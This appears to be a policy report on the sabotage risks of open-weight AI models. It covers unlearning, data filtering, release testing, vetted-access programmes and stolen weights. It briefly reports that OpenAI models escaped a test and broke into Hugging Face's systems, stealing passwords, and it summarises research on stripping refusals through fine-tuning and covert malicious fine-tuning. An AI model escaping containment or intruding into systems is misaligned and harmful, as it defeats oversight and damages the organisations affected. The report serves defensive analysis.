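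Research on removing skills from finished models has found the same overlap. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so removing one damages the other. *UNBIND* (2026) describes a similar conflict between making a model forget particular code and preserving its general programming ability.

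Attack skill would be hard to filter out of training text because attack writing shares terms with ordinary code. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks dangerous passages in training text instead of deleting them, lists keywords typical of hands-on attack writing. The list includes "rootkit" and "backdoor", but also the standard commands for displaying text and reserving memory in the C programming language. A filter that dropped every document containing those commands would remove a great deal of ordinary programming.

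Defenders and attackers both use security work, which makes it even harder to decide what to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) separates the analysis of a flaw, a proof of concept that shows the flaw is real, and an exploit that uses it. In its example of a flaw in the web programming language PHP, the proof of concept crashes the program, while a public exploit gives an attacker control of the server. A company's engineers need the analysis, and often the proof of concept, to check that they have fixed the problem. A filter cannot rely on the names to tell these apart, because public code collections often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

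Evidence supports only parts of this explanation. Several teams have shown that filtering works for biological or medical knowledge. Moonshot's comparison supports the link between hacking and general programming, because K3.1 Pro far outscored K3 even though the company had removed security data from the additional training. Most of that gain must have come from general training or from security material that the filter missed. The comparison can't show which, or how much of the model's skill came from its base model's training data.

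How the models were tested may also explain some of the difference. Deep Ignorance found that filtering failed when the model could read the relevant text, and Moonshot's test always supplied the source code and a hint. Data removal might have looked more effective if Moonshot had asked K3.1 Pro to answer questions about hacking from memory, though a saboteur would have little use for a model that could only do that.

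Some evidence also suggests that attack examples matter. Kimi K3 was good at general programming but weak at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may have learned largely from answers written by Claude, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so those answers would have contained few exploits. Nobody has tested this idea, and K3.1 Pro had overcome most of the weakness three months later.

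A better experiment would be to train two capable models from scratch on the same general code, remove security material from every stage of one model's training, and compare the exploits each can build. No developer is known to have published such a comparison. It would be expensive, but a company that already trains large models could start with smaller ones and see whether the gap in exploit-building ability grows or shrinks as the models get larger.

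### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning would be much cheaper than training a new model, and it has produced some results on computer security. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) used the security questions from the WMDP collection. Its method greatly reduced the model's score on offensive security while barely affecting its general knowledge or its score on ordinary computing questions.

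This shows that a developer can separate the two subjects in a quiz, but not that the model lost the ability to attack a program it is given.

Researchers have removed a practical skill from a model completely, but that skill was programming as a whole. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), they had a model write its own answers to programming problems and then trained it to forget how to solve them. Its success rate on a demanding programming test fell from 57% to zero, and they report that it kept its skill at mathematics. A model that cannot program would be of little help in writing an exploit, but it would also be useless to most businesses that want a programming assistant.

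*UNBIND* alters a model's internal signals while the model is running, to keep it from reproducing particular code. It doesn't change the weights, so, like a provider's filters, it can protect a hosted model but not downloaded weights, which anyone could run without it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that when attackers may have the model itself, as with open-weight models, the dangerous knowledge must be removed, not merely suppressed, which "no current method reliably provides". The survey also warns that a method is only as secure as the strongest attacker it has been tested against. A developer should therefore not treat a low quiz score after unlearning as evidence that a published model is safe.

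### Confining a skill to a removable part

Developers can also let a model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part that they can delete before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one method, which divides the model's weights into a group to keep and a group to discard. Training on dangerous text changes only the discard group. During training on ordinary text, the developer temporarily sets the discard group to zero, so the model learns to work without it. At the end of training, the developer sets that group to zero permanently.

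*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, a design that Kimi K3 also uses. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The method adjusts an existing model by moving its dangerous knowledge into chosen experts. If θ_harm stands for the weights of those experts, θ_std for the weights of the others and θ_router for the router, the training rule is:

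**Dangerous text changes θ_harm and θ_router; ordinary text changes θ_std and θ_router.**

The rest of the model stays fixed. On ordinary text, the router cannot choose the experts in θ_harm, so the other experts handle that text alone. As this continues, the dangerous knowledge those other experts already held is supposed to fade, until the developer can remove the experts in θ_harm and most of the dangerous knowledge with them.

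If this worked for hacking, a developer could keep the full model on its own computers for trusted security teams and publish the version without the dangerous part. Filtering the data before training produces only the weaker model, so a developer that also wants the full model has to train it separately.

Neither method is known to remove the ability to build exploits while leaving programming ability intact. The developer still has to decide which training examples count as dangerous, and general programming examples would go into the part that stays. If a model can learn most of what it needs for an attack from those examples, deleting the other part will leave most of the attack skill in place.

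## How can a developer judge whether a model is safe to release?

A developer can learn a good deal about how dangerous an open-weight model is by removing its refusals and training it for harm, as an attacker would, and then measuring what it can do. OpenAI published such a test for gpt-oss in 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The developer then has to decide how much danger is acceptable. To do this, OpenAI and Moonshot AI relied heavily on comparisons with existing models, but that standard can loosen with every release.

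### Testing the model that others will make

A company can correct some mistakes in a hosted product after launch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies.

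Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated potential harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these refusal rates apply only to the model as released, but a determined attacker will use an altered version.

A test before release also has to account for the better tools and training methods that people will later apply to the model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published two months earlier. Further training alone more than doubled the model's score at building exploits. Few outsiders could have done that training, but those who could were free to start from the published GLM-5.2 weights. The result of a release test therefore depends on how skilled the testers assume an attacker will be.

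### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether gpt-oss was more capable in biology and hacking than existing models, and how much more capable an attacker could make it after release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

The team first trained a copy of the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained the model to be as good as possible at biology or hacking, and kept the altered weights private.

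They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High", its internal label for abilities that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm. If the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it should fall short too.

For hacking, o3 was the only comparison, and the extra training achieved little. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level security puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI rated easy, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from poor time management, misused tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from gaps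 in security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a company's live network.

The training made more difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

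OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half. The team saw no effect when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Removing material on a subject, as the Deep Ignorance team did, probably does much more than reducing it.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available, without significantly advancing them. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company also considered possible attacks and available safeguards.

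The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give those models the same harmful training. The study is less reliable as an estimate of the most an attacker could achieve, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the hacking examples included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that would let it release gpt-oss.

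### How later models changed the baseline

The hacking results soon became a poor guide to new releases. Without hints, gpt-oss had failed on even the easy networks among the five in OpenAI's study. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a simulated company network. That network was not one of the five, so the comparison doesn't measure progress exactly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since defeated a better-protected network.

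Developers also shouldn't assume that training a newer model for hacking would add little, as it did for gpt-oss. gpt-oss was held back mostly by its poor performance on long tasks in general, and newer models are much better at those. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, which probably explains part of its large improvement over GLM-5.2.

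If OpenAI repeated its study today, it would compare a new model with Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of Kimi K2. A model far more dangerous than gpt-oss could then seem to add little to what people can already download.

### Marginal risk as a release test

The comparison with existing models is a way of estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible:

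**Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not**

The argument for comparing a new model with those already available is that if a saboteur can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new one protects nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because a developer can do little to stop misuse once the weights are public.

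Nobody can measure either kind of expected harm directly, so developers compare test scores, which miss some important differences between models. For example, many more attackers could use a model that runs on a laptop than an equally capable one that needs a server. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.

The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. Even the most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone with the hardware to run it could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. But for someone planning sabotage, a hosted model is not an equal substitute because, as KIberblick also notes, no provider can block a person who runs their own copy. A developer that uses hosted models as the baseline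 for its open-weight model should therefore consider what they do for customers with their safeguards on.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose the best downloadable model can complete 20% of the exploits in a test, and developers treat an increase of 5 points as negligible. After eight releases that each add 5 points, the best model can complete 60%, even though every increase was judged negligible. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase from each release. In Z.ai's own tests, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24% to 54% in about ten weeks.

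One way to stop this climb is to set a fixed limit. For example, a developer could decide never to publish a model that can take over a company network with basic protections. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do that some of the time. A developer that kept to the limit now would lose users to Moonshot, and saboteurs could download Kimi anyway. A fixed limit protects businesses only if nearly all the leading developers keep to it, including those in other countries.

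### Moonshot's three-month principle

Moonshot sets its limit relative to the capabilities of hosted models. It defended publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that hosted models that had been public for at least three months were still more capable. Such a limit would allow an open-weight model published in November to be almost as good at hacking as the best hosted model that was public in August.

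Maier reports Moonshot's argument that skills should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. He takes it seriously. The delay does give software makers some time to use the hosted models before anyone can run models with similar skills unsupervised.

But the principle sets no upper limit. If hosted models make another jump like the one in spring 2026, the principle would allow an open-weight model to follow three months later, whether or not businesses had improved their defences. It also requires little at present. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, so a typical developer could follow a three-month rule without withholding anything.

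Each release can then become the baseline for the next. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, another developer can publish a slightly stronger model and argue that it adds little to what saboteurs already have. The word "public" is also ambiguous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. If such a model counted as public, the principle would allow a developer to give everyone capabilities that only registered organisations had.

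Outsiders could not check Moonshot's claim when the company made it, because the test was internal and the weights were not yet available. In AISI's later tests, the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which was four months older. The timing roughly fits the principle, although the model matched Mythos 5 instead of staying behind it.

Moonshot did more than most developers by stating a rule and publishing its model's scores with security data left in and with it removed. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison, which would show whether a developer had reduced the danger or had only compared its model with a worse older one.

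### Z.ai's two-week hold

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps. Casper and colleagues explain that this gives the developer time to watch for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards before making the weights public. They reviewed ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found none whose documentation mentioned staged release.

Z.ai tried this approach on 14 August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The company had wanted a model that was good at finding flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them improved much more than intended. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to have "selected security partners" evaluate it first. Others could still use the model at launch through paid subscriptions and an API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights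 appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to use the two weeks for safety evaluations and security hardening. What it changed is not publicly known. The model card released with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, lists test scores and instructions for running the model, but describes neither the partners' findings nor any changes made because of them. KIberblick also concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

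The card's scores for finding flaws and building exploits are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so the company either did not change the model's hacking skills or did not publish new scores after changing them. Z.ai may have strengthened the model's refusals instead, but they were still easy to bypass when Anthropic tested them in September.

The hold could still have helped defenders. Axios reports that Z.ai claims its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used business software. The company also offered to scan open-source projects. But two weeks is a short time for software makers to confirm a flaw and write a fix, and for businesses to install it.

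Z.ai also announced the length of the hold before its partners had finished testing. A developer that promises a release date can still cancel, but it will be under pressure from customers and competitors not to. The hold would have been a stronger safeguard if Z.ai had said beforehand which results would make it wait longer or keep the weights private.

Even so, the delay was a change in practice. An observer quoted by Baptista and Chen saw it as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated about managing the risks of open-weight models. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model after publication.

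Casper and colleagues describe some technical options between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer can give customers part of a model and keep the rest on its own computers, so nobody else can run the whole model alone. This slows the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. A developer could also encrypt the weights so the model works only with the developer's help, but current methods handle only tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. For now, a temporary hosted release is more practical.

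### Government testers often arrive late

Government institutes can test models without a commercial interest in the result, and they can run the same tests on rival models. But they have often published their findings only after developers released the weights.

| Model | Weights public (2026) | First US or UK government findings | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 22 days after |
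| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 23 July | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 17 September | 20 days after |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November | December | About a month after |

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞, two months after the weights became available.

Businesses can still use findings that arrive after a model's release to learn what to prepare for, and the next developer can use them as a baseline. But the findings come too late to help the first developer decide whether to release the model, and a saboteur may already have a copy by then.

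Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot offered it as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the delay to technical work with the businesses and programmers who would help others run the model. Safety testers also benefited from the delay.

Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their evaluations in the early test, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks. Moonshot published the weights four days after they reported their findings (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). At launch, it had promised to publish them by that date, so the findings did not delay the release.

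A better arrangement would give testers full access several weeks before publication and set the release date only after they had reported. The US government already reviews leading models as part of their release, but *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* describes the government's approach to open models as unresolved. Without a legal duty to wait, early testing depends on each developer's cooperation.

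### What nobody knows how to test

Even an early and independent test could miss serious dangers. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern testing. Besides fine-tuning a model, people can alter it in many other ways, such as combining it with another model or compressing its weights, and no existing set of tests covers them all. Each method also has too many variations to try. If a tester's attacks fail, the model may be well protected, or the tester may have chosen the wrong attacks.

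Researchers have not agreed on how to measure an attacker's effort, and may count training steps, examples, computing or working time. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model that withstands one is therefore not necessarily secure. A business would learn more from an estimate of the money, time and skill an attacker needs, but developers rarely provide one.

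Filtering material out of a model's training data creates another problem for testers, because the model may still be able to look up what was removed and use it. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that compared large models with and without the filtered knowledge on complex tasks when both could search. Until such a study exists, a developer should test a filtered model with the same search tools an attacker would have.

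Testing also has to continue after release, because other people publish derivative models with different skills and safeguards. People have deliberately disabled the safeguards of thousands of language models on Hugging Face. Testing each one would be expensive, especially if the testers also tried to alter it further.

Some of these gaps would be easier to close if developers were more open. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues reviewed, six had documentation that at least briefly described filtering training data for safety, but only gpt-oss had a report on tests of deliberate tampering. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Some major developers also use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage outside researchers from testing their safeguards, but these don't stop an attacker from testing a downloaded copy in private.

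## Does limiting who may use a model keep it from saboteurs?

Restricting access seems to have kept criminals from using the strongest hosted models so far, but they have still attacked companies with other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used its ordinary Claude models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's skills, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This evidence is limited, because Fable had been on sale only since June and very few people had access to Mythos.

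According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can pay for Fable, but access to Mythos is gated, and only users the company has checked can use it.

### What a provider can check

Providers of hosted models combine several controls, because each one misses things that another may catch.

A use policy lists what customers may not do. It doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but it gives the provider grounds to close an account as soon as the provider finds a breach, without waiting for a court ruling.

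Identity checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk, and they give investigators a name. Anthropic can demand identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But knowing who opened an account doesn't reveal what that person intends or who is using the account now. Identity checks can also be wrong, as when one criminal group described in Anthropic's report fraudulently obtained verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces.

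Automatic screening checks the requests and answers themselves. It works best on requests that rarely have a legitimate purpose. Much security work is dual use, so a filter cannot reliably tell attackers from defenders, and a stricter one would block more of both. Hosted models' safeguards did not prevent the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be routed away from the model.

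Bans usually come after some of the damage. One group that Anthropic banned, and suspects of belonging to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, went from first access to bulk theft at a software company within hours. The group also claimed that it could remotely control the current in electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. If that was true, it could have moved from theft to sabotage before Anthropic banned it.

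Even a late ban has some value, because the provider keeps a record of what the attacker did. Anthropic says it used such records to warn victims and authorities and to improve its filters.

### Who gets the less restricted models

If a provider can recognise genuine defenders, it can give them a more permissive model and keep strict filters for everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and other large organisations would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added about 150 more organisations, which each had to meet its security requirements,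 according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Since October, Anthropic has taken applications from a much wider group through its *Cyber Verification Program*. The program has three tiers, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers that its own scheme, Daybreak, has had since August.

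| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
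| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work on general models with fewer blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced flaw research and exploit testing on specialised models |

Anthropic asks for more evidence as the risk rises. An individual applying for Defense Access must show government identification and describe the work. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must prove that the company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves each test. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest tier.

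Some genuine defenders will not qualify. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers (Anthropic). These precautions are reasonable, but they leave two American companies deciding which businesses get the best defensive tools. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

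Even for approved users, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and extortion in all three tiers. That covers almost everything this report calls sabotage. But the rule is hard to enforce by screening alone, because Red Team users are allowed to build the same exploits a saboteur needs. The difference is whether the target's owner gave permission, and a model usually cannot verify that.

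In OpenAI's internal test of advanced security requests, its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red users, carried out 95.0%.

The 2.0% probably understates what a Blue user can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access outperformed the specialised model in the standard test on ExploitBench, which consists entirely of building exploits for Chrome's code engine. The general model can therefore build exploits and will do so in some settings, much as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

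In November OpenAI introduced a newer specialised model which, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses the risk that the model strays from its assigned target more than the risk that a user deliberately names the wrong one.

### How the companies watch approved users

Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their requests so that it can look for misuse. Its staff review the requests that automatic systems flag. Some organisations already had an exemption from data retention for its strongest models, and they can join and keep that exemption. Anthropic then has fewer records to examine if the model is misused through their access.

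Both companies also try to stop other people from using approved accounts. Anthropic requires every participant to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and is phasing out long-lived access keys. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. It also forbids customers to resell access or pass it on.

These account controls matter as much as the initial vetting. A saboteur would probably never pass a Red Team application, but could get access with a key that someone on an approved team left exposed.

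### What the vetted defenders have found

By late May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to the company's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were finding flaws faster than people could confirm, report and fix them.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 flaws that the project had disclosed to software maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. Fixes take time, so the number fixed was bound to be low that early, but it still measures protection at that date better than the 10,000 does.

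OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an intruder gain higher privileges, and three critical flaws in a popular database. It also reports two flaws in Chrome's code engine that an attacker could combine, and Google has issued a fix. These counts can't show which company's scheme works better, because the companies searched different software and counted flaws differently.

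Anthropic and OpenAI have both since funded work to help defenders. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source software. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services.

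Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, on 28 August. The restriction therefore gave defenders less than five months with such a model before anyone could download a rough equivalent. That is long enough to fix many flaws in major software, but not for every business to install the fixes, let alone replace old equipment that no longer receives them.

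Most companies will never apply to either scheme. They benefit when the makers of their software do, provided they install the updates.

### An attacker with several models to choose from

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the best-documented case of an attacker trying models from several companies. The attacker, who spoke Chinese, set up an AI agent to run attacks. The researchers saw the attacker's files because the agent accidentally exposed them to the internet.

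The attacker settled on DeepSeek's model for the automated attacks. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for flawed software, downloaded public exploit code and picked targets, with no recorded human instruction after the first. When its first choice of software failed, it switched to a more widely used program. It found three installations running vulnerable versions but couldn't break into any of them because the pages it needed required a login.

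The attacker had more success working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker used conventional methods to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. All the confirmed harm therefore came from the part of the campaign that DeepSeek's model did not run. As far as the evidence goes, none of it was sabotage, although someone who can run commands on a company's system may well be able to damage it.

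OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. It is unclear how much the attacker had used OpenAI's models by then. The files show signs that OpenAI's coding tool had been used in folders where the attacker developed exploits, but no record of the conversations survives.

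Claude's part was much smaller. The attacker's Claude history contained ten entries, nearly all of them connection tests and checks of which model was running. There are no recorded refusals from Claude because there is no record of the attacker asking it for an attack.

Unit 42 thinks the Western providers' controls probably pushed the attacker towards the most permissive model. That is a plausible reading of the files, but the attacker did not write this down. DeepSeek may also have been cheaper or more familiar, since the attacker already used it to sort news of software flaws.

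The attacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service rather than its open weights, so DeepSeek could have screened the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did. If it had, the published weights would have been the attacker's obvious next choice. Strict controls at one company protect a business only against attackers who can't get a comparable model elsewhere.

### Hugging Face's investigators

In July 2026, a provider's controls blocked defenders who were investigating a break-in. Hugging Face had discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems, stolen passwords and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. The intruder turned out to be the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test, not a saboteur, but any company would have to run the same kind of investigation after an attack.

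Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators first gave the log to leading hosted models. It was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

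The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, though it says such work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

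Other defenders had similar complaints. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the filters (SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*). Kelley's claim was too strong, since OpenAI was already vetting security researchers in June, but such a scheme is of little use to a company that first learns of it during an attack.

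Anthropic has since widened its program. Before October, it offered a single level of access, which covered certain Opus and Sonnet models. Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and it includes access to Mythos. Anthropic does not say it made these changes because of Hugging Face, and it might have made them anyway.

The new arrangement would help a company in the same position only if it had applied beforehand, because Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and the intruder at Hugging Face needed only a weekend. Approved users may still run into refusals, and by default they have to let Anthropic keep their data, which is awkward when the data includes live passwords. A company that can afford to do both should apply in advance and keep a tested open-weight model as a backup.

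### Stolen accounts

An attacker who steals a customer's access bypasses any checks the provider made on that customer. Programs usually connect to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying account. Anthropic found criminals searching for these keys on a large scale, to use or sell. The thief uses the model for free, and the provider's records attribute that use to an innocent company.

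A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, according to Anthropic's misuse report. The targets were European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the intruder back in. Companies should check their backups before restoring them.

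Other criminals tried to reach an unreleased Claude model. The Russian-speaking group broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole its keys and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says every attempt to reach such a model failed, and that the group never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

A stolen key is much less dangerous than a stolen model. The provider's filters still screen the thief's requests, and the provider can cancel the key for good once someone notices the theft. Businesses can notice the theft sooner by treating their AI keys like any other password to an important system and watching for use they can't explain.

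### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would effectively have an open-weight model, and the provider would lose every control over how the thief used it. Withholding a model from the public therefore protects businesses only while the provider can keep the weights secure.

Limiting who receives a model's weights has failed before. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks copies were circulating online. Each approved recipient held a complete copy, so a single leak was enough to make the model public. Today's programs that give defenders access to a model avoid this problem because the model stays on computers run by the provider or its cloud partners.

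*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the policy institute RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack that someone could try in order to steal a model, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It proposes five levels of security, matched to increasingly capable attackers. The large size of the files helps the defender somewhat, because a provider can limit how much data leaves the machines that store a model and investigate unusually large transfers.

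Criminal gangs probably have easier options than stealing a model's weights, given how good the free models are. Governments have more reason to steal weights and more means of doing it. A state that wanted to sabotage foreign companies, as Russia did with NotPetya, might think a few months' advantage worth the effort.

### Fine-tuning a model without holding it

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version that runs on the provider's computers. This lets the customer change the model in some of the ways that would otherwise require having its weights.

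In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, but to a lesser extent.

Unlike the publisher of open weights, the provider can screen the training examples, add examples of refusals to the customer's data, and test the finished model before the customer may use it. Qi and colleagues found that adding safety examples helped but did not fully restore the original safeguards. Screening also has limits. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues used data in which each example looked innocent to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions 99% of the time.

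Both experiments used old models, and providers may have improved their checks since. The experiments are still a reason to vet access to fine-tuning separately. A provider could offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or not offer it for the models that are best at hacking. If a customer makes a harmful version despite these checks, the provider can screen how the customer uses it and delete it.

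### Training a rival on a model's answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights, by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from building competing models this way.

A US official alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's misuse report gives more detail. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Moonshot. It says that the company secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, this involved almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes another 151 million exchanges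 to Alibaba.

These figures come from Anthropic's internal records, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. The figures are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check them. They also do not show how much of any model's hacking skill came from Claude.

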